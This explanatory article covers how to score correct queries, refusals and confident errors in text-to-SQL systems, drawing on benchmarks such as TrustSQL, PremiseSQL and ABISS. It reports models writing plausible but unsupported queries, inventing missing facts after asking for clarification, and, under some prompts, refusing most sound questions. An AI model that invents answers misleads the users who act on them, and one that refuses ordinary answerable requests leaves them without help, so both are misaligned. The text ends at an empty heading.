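# Scoring abstention in text-to-SQL systems: how to count correct queries, refusals and confident errors

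## What a text-to-SQL system can get right and wrong

A text-to-SQL system uses a language model to translate a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard database language. The database then runs the query and returns an answer. This allows people who cannot write SQL, such as a nurse or a sales manager, to get information from a database. Some systems can also refuse, or abstain, by returning no query when the question lies beyond the data or when the query would probably be wrong. Refusals make evaluation harder, because counting only correct queries gives a system no credit for refusing, while counting only errors favors a system that never answers.

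A relational database stores its data in tables. Suppose a concert promoter keeps this (fictitious) one, under the name `show`:

| show_id | hall | first_night | attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Riverside | yes | 980 |
| 2 | Riverside | no | 1512 |
| 3 | Old Exchange | no | 1140 |
| 4 | Old Exchange | yes | 1875 |
| 5 | Riverside | no | 1125 |

The schema lists the database's tables, the columns in each and the links between the tables. Here it has one table with four columns. For the question "What was the average attendance?" the right query is `SELECT avg(attendance) FROM show`, which returns the mean of the attendance column, 1326.4.

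The right SQL depends on the schema as much as on the question, and a system can misread either. *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for all drugs, which becomes `SELECT drug FROM prescriptions` in the hospital database MIMIC-III and `SELECT drugname FROM medication` in another hospital database, eICU.

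### Why a wrong query is hard to notice

*TAHOE* (2026), a paper on improving text-to-SQL systems from experience, distinguishes syntax errors, where the database rejects the query, from semantic errors, where the query runs but returns the wrong data. A syntax error is obvious at once and takes up little of the user's time. To find a semantic error, someone has to compare the result with a known correct answer or check the query by hand, and a user who could easily do either would need the system less.

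*TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring them), reports a case that fits the table above. The question was "What is the average attendance capacity for all the shows?" The database recorded how many people attended each show but had no column for how many the venue could hold. The question passed both of the system's safeguards, a screen for unanswerable questions and a check on the finished query. The system wrote `SELECT avg(attendance) FROM show` and returned 1326.4. That is a believable number of people for a venue to hold, but it is the average attendance, not the average capacity.

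The mistake is easy to spot with four columns on the page. The hospital data in the same benchmark has 113 columns in 17 tables, and few users will know offhand whether a given column exists.

A single query can also contain several faults. *SQLens* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how many women opened accounts at a bank's Jesenik branch. The generated query returned 0 instead of 26. Its condition on the branch name matched nothing, and it looked for the gender "Female" where the database stores "F". With both conditions fixed, the query would still have been wrong, returning 23, because it also linked clients to accounts through two identifiers that do not correspond. A user might have doubted the 0, but hardly anyone would have doubted the 23. A suspicious result does not prove that a query is wrong, since a count of zero is sometimes correct. But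 *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) lists queries that run successfully and return only zeros, empty results or NULLs (SQL's mark for a missing value) as a common class of error across the models it covers.

Even people who know SQL can miss these mistakes. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave twelve tasks to twenty professionals and graduate students who knew SQL. Ten wrote their queries by hand, and the other ten used a commercial text-to-SQL tool that let them see and edit the generated query. The tool's users answered 46% of the tasks correctly, against 64% for those who worked by hand. With so few participants the gap may be chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points without one session in which the tool kept timing out. More relevant to scoring, most of the wrong answers failed silently, with a query that ran and returned a plausible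 table, and users' positive remarks during a task did not reliably predict a correct result. The failures were silent partly because the tool discarded any query that failed to run, so users never saw those errors. The tool relied on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A stronger model would presumably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones would be no easier to notice.

### Five outcomes

Whether a refusal is right depends on whether the question is answerable. A question is answerable if some SQL query on the given database returns the right answer, and unanswerable if no such query exists. TrustSQL calls unanswerable questions "infeasible". The database may lack the necessary column, as with attendance capacity. The question may also ask for something SQL doesn't do, such as identifying which factors most influence attendance, or require knowledge from outside the database. Answerability depends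 on the database as well as the question, so the capacity question becomes answerable if the promoter adds a column for capacity.

Once a system can refuse, every response has one of five outcomes. Each letter in the table below names an outcome and also stands for the number of times it occurs in a test, so A is also the number of correct queries. All the examples refer to the promoter's table.

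| Symbol | Outcome | Question | Response | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct query: answerable, right query | What was the average attendance? | `SELECT avg(attendance) FROM show`, giving 1326.4 | I |
| M | missed answer: answerable, refusal | Which hall had the largest audience? | refusal, though a query would return Old Exchange | II |
| W | wrong query: answerable, wrong query | What was the average attendance on first nights? | `SELECT avg(attendance) FROM show`, giving 1326.4 instead of 1427.5 | III |
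| U | unsupported query: unanswerable, a query anyway | What is the average attendance capacity? | `SELECT avg(attendance) FROM show`, giving 1326.4 | IV |
| R | correct refusal: unanswerable, refusal | What aircraft does the conductor own? | refusal | V |

The same query with the same result appears three times, once as a success and twice as a failure, so nobody can label an output from the SQL alone. The user has even less information. They see only a value or a refusal, so A, W and U look alike, and so do M and R. Only an evaluator who knows which questions have answers, and what those answers are, can tell these outcomes apart.

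The last column gives the region numbers from TrustSQL, by Lee and colleagues, which treats regions I and V as desirable, III and IV as undesirable, and II as neutral. Calling a missed answer neutral is a judgement about its consequences. A user who gets a refusal is roughly where they were before asking and can look elsewhere, whereas a user who gets 1326.4 as a seating capacity may book a hall based on that figure. The neutral label is lenient in settings where delay itself causes harm.

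### Why plain accuracy gives no reason to refuse

The traditional measure in this field is accuracy on answerable questions, which is the number of correct queries divided by the number of answerable questions, or A/(A+M+W). Suppose a test has ten questions, eight of them answerable. A bold system writes a query for all ten. It gets six of the answerable questions right and two wrong, and it invents answers to the two unanswerable questions. A cautious system answers only five questions, all correctly, and refuses the rest.

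| System | A | M | W | U | R | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6/8 = 75% |
| Cautious | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5/8 = 62.5% |

The bold system scores 12.5 points higher, even though four of its ten answers are false. In this formula, a missed answer and a wrong query each add one to the denominator and nothing to the numerator, so replacing a refusal with a guess never lowers the score, and a correct guess raises it. The formula doesn't include U or R. A developer who wants the highest accuracy therefore has a reason to remove the option to refuse.

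An experiment in TrustSQL shows the same effect. Lee and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer 476 answerable questions about flights. When it always wrote a query, its accuracy was 81.5%, with 88 wrong queries. They then sampled five queries for each question and kept an answer only if all five agreed. Wrong queries fell to 14 and accuracy to 34.5%. Some of that fall in accuracy is a real loss, since the stricter rule threw away more than half of the correct queries. But accuracy doesn't reflect the drop in wrong queries, so a reader who saw only the two percentages would conclude that the second system was simply much worse.

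### How benchmarks came to include refusals

For a long time the main benchmarks did not test refusal, because every question in them had an answer. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) collected 10,181 questions on 200 databases and deliberately excluded any that were vague or depended on outside knowledge, such as a request for the most popular class at a university, where "popular" could refer to ratings or to enrolment. Yu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that real users ask such questions, but left them to later work because the task was already hard enough. The best model they tried matched the reference query on 12.4% of questions. Two papers in 2020 added unanswerable questions. *Photon* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2020) presented a system that flags questions it cannot translate, along with 5,330 such questions made by altering Spider's questions and schemas, so that "How many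 countries exist?" became "How many are there?" A few months later, *Did You Ask a Good Question?* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) introduced TriageSQL, a set of 390,000 questions that a model must label as answerable or as one of four unanswerable types. The baseline model averaged 60% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and only 17% on ambiguous questions. Models write no SQL in TriageSQL, so it cannot show how a mistake in labelling combines with a mistake in the query.

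In *EHRSQL*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) combined the two tasks. They asked staff at a Korean university hospital what they would want to look up in patient records, collected 1,742 utterances from 222 people, and kept the unanswerable ones in the dataset, such as a request for the date of a patient's next visit. Unanswerable questions make up a third of the validation and test sets. Systems were scored by F1 on correctly answered questions, which rewards well-placed refusals. On one database, a baseline model's score rose from 76.6 to 89.9 when it declined the questions it was least certain about. But F1 cannot be adjusted for how much harm a false answer does, which may be the main concern in a hospital. *TrustSQL* (2024) introduced a reliability score that subtracts a penalty, chosen by the evaluator, for every wrong or unsupported query. Its test sets cover flights, university courses,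 hospital records and Spider's mixed databases, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Lee and colleagues used the same score that year to rank eight teams in a shared task they organised on hospital records.

Recent models still usually write a query when they should not. In *PremiseSQL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) took 1,800 sound questions, introduced one flaw into each question or its schema, and gave both versions to 16 models. When simply told to generate SQL, with an empty query allowed, the models recognised 32% of the flaws on average, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, recognised 49%. They usually failed by making an assumption without stating it. For example, if a database does not settle who counts as a person, a model asked about the "person with id 5" may read "person" as "actor" and write the query anyway. The flawed set is somewhat broader than the unanswerable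 questions defined above, because it includes ambiguous questions for which several queries are defensible. Models overlooked ambiguity and unclear intent more often than other flaws.

Stronger instructions helped the models detect more flawed questions but made them write SQL for fewer sound ones. When the prompt warned that the question might contain errors, the average detection rate rose to 67%, and the models still wrote SQL for 90% of the sound questions. When the prompt asserted that the question was flawed, detection rose to 93%, but the models wrote SQL for only 52% of the sound questions. The most extreme case was the largest Qwen3.5 model, which caught 97% of the flaws but wrote SQL for only 0.4% of the sound questions.

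## Choosing test questions, with and without an answer

A test of refusals needs both answerable and unanswerable questions. A system that refuses everything would get a perfect score if every question were unanswerable, and a test with only answerable questions can't show whether a system invents answers to questions that have none. The choice of questions within each group also matters, because models detect some kinds of unanswerable question almost every time and often miss others. If a test is built carelessly, the wording alone can reveal which questions have no answer.

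### Kinds of unanswerable question

Lee and colleagues included 2,470 unanswerable questions in TrustSQL, divided about equally among five types. The table gives an example of each type and the share of those questions that a filter built on GPT-4o caught before the system wrote any SQL.

| Kind | Example | Caught, hospital records | Caught, Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing column, similar to a real one | The age of a kennel's staff, when only the dogs have an age column | 78.4% | 84.0% |
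| Missing column, related to the data | "Which orchestra has the most members?", with no column for members | 72.5% | 97.0% |
| Missing column, unrelated to the data | The product category of a battle | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| Task beyond SQL | Drawing a chart or searching the web | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| Outside knowledge | "What advantages does diversity bring to an orchestra?" | 99.5% | 99.2% |

For the first three kinds, Lee and colleagues invented a column and asked about it as though it existed. Some earlier datasets were made by deleting a real column instead, but inventing one lets the evaluator control how closely it resembles the real ones. For tasks beyond SQL, they used GPT-4 to list 27 things that an assistant with other tools might do with the data, such as detecting anomalies, and then wrote the questions by hand. GPT-4 drafted the questions that require outside knowledge. They left out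 questions that need only one outside fact, such as a request for patients born after the Second World War, where a model could supply the date and write a reasonable query.

The mix of unanswerable questions can change the result considerably. On the hospital records, the GPT-4o screen caught about 89% of unanswerable questions. It would have caught 99% if the set had contained only questions about unrelated columns and questions that needed outside knowledge, and 72.5% if it had contained only questions about related columns. Which kinds are hardest to catch also depends on the method. When GPT-4o checked the finished query instead of screening the question, it stopped 93% of the hospital questions about related columns but only 28% of those that needed outside knowledge. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones would presumably catch more, but an evaluator still needs to include every kind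 and report a separate result for each to see where a system fails.

It is harder to confirm that a question is unanswerable than that it is answerable, because one correct query proves that an answer exists, but nobody can try every query to rule one out. Lee and colleagues reviewed their questions repeatedly with GPT-4. *SCARE* (2025), a benchmark on hospital records, used three annotators who knew SQL and kept a question only if all three agreed that it belonged to its category. *Query Carefully* (2025) used GPT-4o to draft questions about a cancer database, and its authors selected 80 of them, ten for each of eight kinds. Ten questions are enough to find gross failures, but a single mistake changes the result for that kind by ten percentage points.

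Whether a question counts as answerable sometimes depends on a convention. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026) still has no unanswerable questions in its test sets but recommends adding them. One of its examples asks which Dutch cities have more inhabitants than Amsterdam. The question falsely assumes that such cities exist, but a query can answer it correctly by returning an empty list, so it is answerable under the definition used here. Evaluators should decide how to classify such cases, and record the decision, before they see any system's output.

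### Choosing the answerable questions

Lee and colleagues took TrustSQL's answerable questions from four existing datasets and had to repair two of those datasets, on flights and university courses. Some reference queries returned nothing, so a wrong query that also returned nothing would have counted as correct. The team changed the values in those questions until the reference query returned a result. Other questions used "today" without giving a date, or "I" without identifying the student, so the team added the missing details.

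The test questions also varied in familiarity. In the flight, course and hospital data, a quarter of the SQL structures in the test set do not occur in the training set. A structure is a query without its specific values, so queries for flights to Denver and flights to Atlanta share one. GPT-3.5, which received similar training examples in its prompt, answered 93% of medium-difficulty flight questions correctly when the structure was familiar and 48% when it was new. Unfamiliar questions also caused more unnecessary refusals. The GPT-4o screen let through 99% of the familiar medium-difficulty flight questions but only 83% of the unfamiliar ones. A test with only familiar questions would have missed many of the wrong queries and unnecessary refusals.

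### Ambiguous questions

Some questions have more than one reasonable answer. Suppose a user asks the concert promoter's database which hall is more popular. Riverside has the higher total attendance (3,617 against 3,015), but Old Exchange has the higher average attendance (1,507.5 against 1,205.7). A system could reasonably refuse because the question doesn't specify a measure. It could ask the user which one they mean, since a short reply would resolve the ambiguity and take little of their time. It could also guess if nearly everyone who asks this question means the same thing, preferably stating which measure it used.

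Benchmarks differ in how they handle these questions. Lee and colleagues left them out of TrustSQL because resolving them takes a conversation. Lin and colleagues included them in PremiseSQL among the flawed questions, for which the right response is to write no query. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) makes them a separate type and tests systems in conversation with a simulated user. It defines a question as ambiguous if at least two valid queries for it can return different results. The next table shows how each approach treats the question about the halls. The middle column represents an ordinary test whose only reference query uses total attendance.

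| Response | PremiseSQL | One reference query | ABISS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | success | missed answer | failure |
| Uses total attendance without asking | failure | correct query | right for one user, wrong for another |
| Uses average attendance without asking | failure | wrong query | right for one user, wrong for another |
| Asks, then follows the reply | success, as it wrote no query at first | missed answer, as the test ends there | success |

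Sullutrone and colleagues had three open models, each with about 120 billion parameters, write candidate questions for 22 databases. The questions covered seven kinds of ambiguity and four kinds of unanswerable question. One kind of ambiguity is vagueness, as in "recent courses". Another is a phrase like "professors and students in engineering", where "in engineering" may describe both groups or only the students. Each ambiguous question came with two interpretations. Both had their own reference query and a note of the intended meaning for the simulated user.

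The candidates then went through ten checks, and about 37% survived. In several checks the models voted, but a model could not vote on a question it had written. An ambiguous question stayed only if its two reference queries returned different results and if, for each interpretation, another model got the right result when given the note. An unanswerable question stayed only if the other models failed to write a query that the voters accepted as an answer. "Unanswerable" in ABISS therefore means that these models found no answer, which doesn't prove that none exists.

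The result was 5,855 questions, counting the two interpretations of an ambiguous question separately. Two experts reviewed 130 of them. They agreed that 39 of the 40 unanswerable questions had no answer, but accepted only 83% of the reference queries. They judged both readings natural for 84% of the ambiguous questions. Absolute scores on ABISS therefore contain some error, though comparisons between systems are less affected because all systems are tested on the same questions.

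In ABISS, a system may ask up to three clarifying questions before it has to write a query or explain why it cannot. ABISS has two main scores. Execution accuracy is the share of answerable and ambiguous questions for which the final query returns the result the user wanted. Feedback accuracy is the share of unanswerable questions for which a panel of models accepts the system's explanation. A query for an unanswerable question lowers both scores, and so does an explanation that an answerable or ambiguous question has no answer. A needless refusal therefore lowers the scores at least as much as a wrong query, whereas TrustSQL treats it as neutral. These mistakes also add to the denominators, so two systems' percentages may be based on different numbers of questions.

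Sullutrone and colleagues tested ten models, which recognised 98% to 99% of the answerable questions as answerable and 85% to 89% of the unanswerable ones as unanswerable, but classified about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable. Failing to ask for clarification reduced accuracy the most. On ambiguous questions about databases from BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL dataset, models that were told the kind of ambiguity but had to respond at once reached an execution accuracy of 20.3%. Accuracy rose to 64.6% when they could ask and to 72.4% when they were given the intended meaning at the start. The 20.3% figure is low partly because models that could not ask often declined to write a query.

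Asking helped less on unanswerable questions, where the simulated user gives no useful reply. Models that had asked went on to write a query in 51% of cases, compared with 24% on the same questions when they could not ask. They sometimes made up the missing information. One query took a "gold badge" to mean a reputation of at least 1,000, a number found in neither the question nor the supplied notes. An evaluator who counts a clarifying question as a refusal would miss these failures, because the model writes the query a turn later.

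The results also give some support for guessing, because models that answered an ambiguous question without asking tended to choose the same reading. On the 259 questions where at least five models showed a preference, an average of 94% of those models preferred the same reading, compared with 64% if each had chosen at random. That reading may also be the one most people intend, but ABISS cannot be used to test this because it assigns one simulated user to each reading, which makes the two readings equally common. Without data on what real users mean, the safest course is to keep ambiguous questions in a separate group and state which responses count as acceptable.

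### When the wording gives away the label

Answerability depends on the database, so a system should have to check the schema to tell whether a question is answerable. In EHRSQL, the hospital dataset, the question's wording was often enough to tell. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Detecting Unanswerable Questions in EHRSQL*, examined a validation set with 760 answerable and 362 unanswerable questions. The word "department" appeared in 39 unanswerable questions and one answerable question. "Appointment" appeared in 25 unanswerable questions and "phone" in 21, and neither appeared in any answerable ones. These words appeared almost only in unanswerable questions because the database has no information on those subjects.

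Yang and colleagues then built a filter that refused any question containing words or short phrases that were much more common in the unanswerable questions. They added it to a system that refused whenever the model's confidence score was too low. Without the filter, the system had to refuse most questions, including most of the answerable ones, to keep 99% of its queries correct on the validation set, and its F1 on the test set was 22.3. With the filter, F1 rose to 93.2. Nearly all of the improvement came from matching words and phrases, without any understanding of the question or the database.

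Lee and colleagues trace the problem to the hospital poll behind the dataset in their overview of the 2024 shared task. The staff had seen examples of unsuitable questions, and the unanswerable ones they submitted were mistakes and varied little. A word filter could be useful in that hospital if staff often ask for phone numbers. But a good score with the filter does not show that a system would notice when a question needs a plausible column that the database lacks, and the filter would refuse valid questions in a hospital that does store phone numbers.

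Song, Ward and colleagues (2026) later found the same weakness with a more general method in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*. They drew new pools of questions from EHRSQL and trained a simple classifier on word counts, giving more weight to rarer words. Its only input was the question, with no schema or SQL. The classifier reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.955. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unanswerable question gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen answerable one, so random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

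The reason was the format of the questions. The unanswerable ones came from about 16 short templates that read like topic labels, with a median length of 17 characters, while the answerable ones came from about 100 templates for full questions. Song and colleagues did not let any template appear in both training and testing, so the classifier could not rely on memorising templates, but it could still learn that short labels tend to have no answer. They conclude that the same pattern explains part of their own monitor's high score. That monitor reads an agent's work and flags unanswerable questions.

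Evaluators can reduce the leak in several ways. Yang and colleagues re-split the data so that most questions with telltale words fell in the test set, where a filter built on the validation set would not recognise them. The filter then raised F1 only from 60.0 to 62.1. Re-splitting makes the existing questions harder to exploit but adds no variety. For the shared task, Lee and colleagues added TrustSQL's unanswerable hospital questions to the validation and test sets. Yang and colleagues also suggest writing answerable questions that contain the telltale words. For example, if "capacity" appears only in unanswerable questions about the promoter's halls, the evaluator can add "Ignoring capacity, which hall had the largest audience?"

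A question's wording can also reveal its source. Annotators for *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* found machine-written English questions wordier than would be expected from real users. If people write the answerable questions and a model writes the unanswerable ones, a system could learn to tell them apart by style. The simplest check is to train a word-count classifier on the questions alone before releasing the test. A score well above 0.5 means that some of the labels can be predicted from the wording.

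### Pairing each flawed question with its original

Another way to limit such clues is to pair each flawed question with a nearly identical sound one. PremiseSQL, by Lin and colleagues, contains 1,800 such pairs, 200 for each of nine kinds of flaw. For eight kinds, GPT-5.1 introduced the flaw into a question from Spider or BIRD, and a second model and then human reviewers checked the result. Ambiguity was especially hard to produce on purpose, and GPT-5.1 wrote 4,280 candidates to get the final 200. For the ninth kind, Lin and colleagues altered the schema given to the model being tested. The flaws are still artificial, as they acknowledge, and may differ from the mistakes that users make.

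Each of the 16 models answered all 3,600 questions under three prompts. The base prompt only asked for SQL, the implicit prompt warned of possible errors, and the explicit prompt stated that there was a flaw, which is false for the original questions. The explicit prompt also left out the instruction to generate SQL, so some of its effect on the original questions may come from the change of task.

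The main measure on the flawed questions is an abstention score: 1 for a full refusal, 0 for a complete query and 0.5 for something in between. On the original questions, Lin and colleagues recorded how often the model wrote SQL. The table gives the abstention score first and the SQL rate second.

| Model | Base | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 0.177 / 0.988 | 0.635 / 0.903 | 0.936 / 0.523 |
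| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.402 / 0.984 | 0.509 / 0.969 | 0.726 / 0.788 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.240 / 0.938 | 0.906 / 0.455 | 0.983 / 0.149 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.142 / 1.000 | 0.706 / 0.995 | 0.934 / 0.941 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.276 / 1.000 | 0.692 / 0.955 | 0.965 / 0.352 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.054 / 0.992 | 0.690 / 0.737 | 0.998 / 0.004 |

If the test included only the flawed questions, the explicit prompt would look very successful, and Qwen3.5-397B would rank first even though it also refused nearly all the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would rank only twelfth, although it still wrote SQL for 94% of the originals and so was one of the few models that could tell the two groups apart under this prompt. The implicit prompt measures judgement more fairly because it doesn't tell the model what to conclude. Even under that prompt, DeepSeek V3.2 got the highest abstention score largely by refusing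 more than half of the sound questions.

Scores again varied widely with the kind of flaw. Under the implicit prompt, the average abstention score was 0.92 for questions that contradict themselves and 0.85 for tasks beyond SQL, but only 0.21 for ambiguous questions and 0.20 for those with unclear intent. Without these last two kinds, the overall average would be 0.757 instead of 0.635. An evaluator who accepts sensible guesses on ambiguous questions would therefore rate the same models considerably higher.

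Pairs also allow a stricter score. *Dr. No* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, reports "dual accuracy", which gives credit only when a model answers the solvable question correctly and refuses the unsolvable version. A system that always answers would score zero, as would one that always refuses. Lin and colleagues do not report this score, but its upper limit can be worked out from their figures. Under the base prompt, the models could have scored at most about 18% on average, because they refused so few flawed questions. Under the explicit prompt, Qwen3.5-397B could have scored at most 0.4%, because it answered so few of the original questions.

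The rate at which models write SQL for the originals does not show whether the SQL is right. Lin and colleagues measured correctness separately on 1,726 originals with a reliable reference result. Under the base prompt, the models wrote SQL for 98.7% of these questions and were correct on 71.3%. Under the explicit prompt, they wrote SQL for 52.4% and were correct on 39.9%. The explicit prompt therefore removed about two correct queries for every wrong one on these questions.

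## Deciding what counts as a correct query and what counts as a refusal

The evaluator has to sort each output into one of the five outcomes (A, M, W, U or R). For an answerable question, the evaluator decides whether the query is right, usually by comparing it with a reference query written by an annotator. The evaluator also has to decide whether the system refused, which can be unclear when it replies with an error message, an empty table or a paragraph of general advice. Labeling mistakes distort scores more here than in ordinary text-to-SQL tests, because a penalty for wrong queries multiplies their effect.

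### Comparing results on one database

Most benchmarks use execution match to decide whether a query is correct. A program runs the generated query and the reference query on the benchmark's database, and the generated query counts as correct if it returns the same result. Comparing the text of the two queries doesn't work well, because SQL offers many ways to write the same request.

Checks differ in what they count as "the same result". BIRD's official check treats each result as a set of rows, so order and repetition don't matter. On the concert promoter's table, `SELECT hall FROM show` returns five rows and `SELECT DISTINCT hall FROM show` returns two, but the check would count them as equal because both contain only Riverside and Old Exchange. Other checks can be too strict. Song and colleagues found that EHRSQL's exact comparison can fail an answer for its format, such as 90 where the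 reference result is 90.0.

A larger problem is that two different queries can return the same table by chance. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, give an example from BIRD's medical data. The question asks how many male patients with Behçet's disease, tested between 1995 and 1997, did not stay in hospital. The reference query and the generated query both link patients to their examinations and apply the same conditions, but they count different things:

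- Reference: `SELECT count(patient.id) ...` counts matching examinations.
- Generated: `SELECT count(DISTINCT patient.id) ...` counts matching patients.

Both queries return 2, because each of the two patients in this database has one matching examination. If the hospital added a patient with two matching examinations, the reference query would return 4 and the generated query 3. Klopfenstein and colleagues consider both readings defensible, since the question might be about the hospital's workload. But the question asks for patients, so the generated query seems to fit it more naturally.

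Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, estimated how often two different queries return the same result when tested on only one database. They made single changes to Spider's reference queries, such as dropping a condition or reversing a comparison, and kept the 832 altered queries that returned a different result from the original on at least one of many test databases. On the database supplied with the benchmark, 7.0% of these queries returned the same result as the original.

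Execution match also requires a reference query, and questions from live users don't come with one, as *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out. It is therefore better suited to prepared tests than to monitoring a system in use.

### Several databases, model judges and human experts

Evaluators can reduce chance matches by running both queries on several databases that share a schema but hold different data, and requiring the same result on all of them. Spider has had such a test suite since 2020. Liu and colleagues found 688 pairs of reference queries that answer different questions but return the same result on Spider's original databases. Only three of those pairs still matched on every database in the suite.

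Klopfenstein and colleagues built a program that searches for a small database, with at most five rows per table, on which the two queries return different results. They applied it to ten systems' answers to BIRD questions. Accuracy was 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points lower than under BIRD's own check, and the top system dropped to third place.

A query can differ from the reference and still be correct. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 cases where one system's query differed from the reference. The reference was wrong in more than half of them, the generated query was wrong in 26%, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed BIRD's check but differed from the reference on some other database. The reference was wrong on 31 of these questions, and the systems were wrong on two.

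A language model can also act as judge. Song and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to decide whether an agent's result was equivalent to the reference result, even if the format differed. The agent answered 5,119 hospital questions, and 34.6% of its answers were correct by exact match. The judge then reviewed the answers that had failed and accepted 1,294, which raised the figure to 59.9%.

To check the judge, two authors independently rated 100 of the answers it had judged, without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with each other on 93, and the judge agreed with them on 69 of those, or 74%. It accepted 11 answers that the raters rejected and rejected 13 that they accepted, so its mistakes nearly cancelled out in the overall accuracy figure. Its labels are therefore good enough for estimating average accuracy but less reliable for setting a refusal threshold, which depends on knowing which particular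 answers were wrong. The judge also never received answers that had passed exact match, so it could not catch chance matches.

Showing a judge the query results doesn't always help. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026), which studies SQL queries that call AI models, reports that a prompt-based evaluator accepted a query with `UNION DISTINCT`, which removes duplicate rows, when the question required `UNION ALL`, which keeps them. The two happened to return the same rows on that database. Execution match also did poorly on queries that call AI models. On one of the two database systems tested, it accepted only 36% of the queries people had judged correct.

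Human experts can compare a query directly with the question, without relying on a reference query. Liu and colleagues had two SQL experts judge 1,028 answers, and the experts agreed on whether an answer was right or wrong in 97.9% of cases. This is laborious because the experts had to run every query as well as read it.

| Method | Typical wrong acceptance | Typical wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|
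| Execution match on one database | Different queries that agree by chance | Right answer in another format, or a faulty reference |
| Agreement on several databases | Query that repeats the reference's mistake | Faulty reference, or a difference that only unrealistic data reveals |
| Language-model judge | Plausible but wrong result | Equivalent result that the judge misreads |
| Human experts | Error that the expert overlooks | Valid reading that the expert doesn't consider |

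### A 10% guarantee under expert labels

Liu and colleagues tested how much the choice of labels matters for systems that refuse. They used Spider-Realistic, a set of 508 questions that rephrases part of Spider, and four SQL-specialised models built on the Qwen family. Each model wrote 50 queries per question. The system grouped the queries that returned the same result and took its answer from the largest group. That group's share of the 50 queries was the confidence score, so 40 matching queries gave a score of 0.8. The system refused when the score was below a threshold.

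They set the threshold with conformal risk control, a statistical method that limits how often a system gives a wrong answer. In each of 200 trials, they split the questions at random into two halves of 254. They used the first half to find the lowest threshold that met the limit and the second half to measure how often the system was wrong. With a limit of 10%, the condition on the first half is

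(wrong answers + 1) / (254 + 1) ≤ 0.10,

which allows at most 24 wrong answers. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next, unseen question as if the system had answered it wrongly.

The resulting guarantee covers only future questions from the same source as the first half. It limits the chance of a wrong answer to 10% over all questions, counting refusals as harmless, so a system that answers half the questions could get 20% of its answers wrong and still meet the limit. The guarantee also depends on the labels used to set the threshold, because they define which answers count as wrong.

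Liu and colleagues compared two automatic labelling methods. One used the single database supplied for each of the 19 schemas, as is usual. The other also required agreement on a test suite of 24 to 59 further databases per schema. When they set the threshold using the supplied database, all four systems had a risk of about 10% by that database's labels. The same answers had a risk of 13% to 20% by the test suite's labels.

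The experts also labeled the answers from two of the models. They saw the question, the schema and the generated query, but not the reference query, the confidence score or the automatic labels. The table shows the share of all questions that each system answered incorrectly when its threshold was set for a 10% limit using the supplied database.

| Model | Supplied database | Test suite | Experts |
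|---|---|---|---|
| XiYanSQL-QwenCoder-32B | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-AutoSQL-32B | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

By the experts' labels, the risk was about twice the limit for one model and 1.7 times the limit for the other. These figures use the test suite's label for the few answers the experts left undecided. Under the other ways of labeling these answers that Liu and colleagues tried, the risk by the experts' labels was still 6 to 12 points higher than the risk based on the supplied database.

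The test suite is the stricter method, but it wasn't a safe substitute for the experts. It underestimated the risk for one model and overestimated it for the other. The experts judged only about 37% of XiYanSQL's rejected answers and 36% of Kwai-AutoSQL's to be wrong. They also judged 18% and 15% of the accepted answers, respectively, to be wrong. Because the suite accepted many more answers than it rejected, most of the wrong answers were among those it accepted. Before any refusals, about 72 of XiYanSQL's 93 wrong answers had passed on every test database.

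To find out why the suite rejected so many acceptable answers, Liu and colleagues had a language model classify all 2,779 rejections across the four models. It labelled 35% as semantic errors, meaning that the query answered the question wrongly. Among the 521 answers that passed on the supplied database but failed on the suite, the share was only 26%. Most of the other rejections fell into three groups:

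- **Suspected faults in the reference query (32%).** The generated query seemed to fit the question better than the reference did.
- **Underspecified questions (26%).** For example, if two dogs tie for youngest, one query may return both and another only one.
- **Unrealistic test data (6%).** The queries differed only on data that a real database would not contain, such as one country name with several country codes.

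Experts have checked only the first of these categories. In a separate audit, two other experts found defective reference queries for 55% of the 73 questions the language model had flagged, compared with 20% of a sample of examined questions without a flag. The individual percentages are therefore uncertain, but the experts' labels support the main finding that most rejections were not semantic errors. The study also covers only one family of benchmarks and one family of models, and the expert risk figures come from a single run of two models, so the gap may be smaller or larger in other systems.

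### Errors in the reference queries

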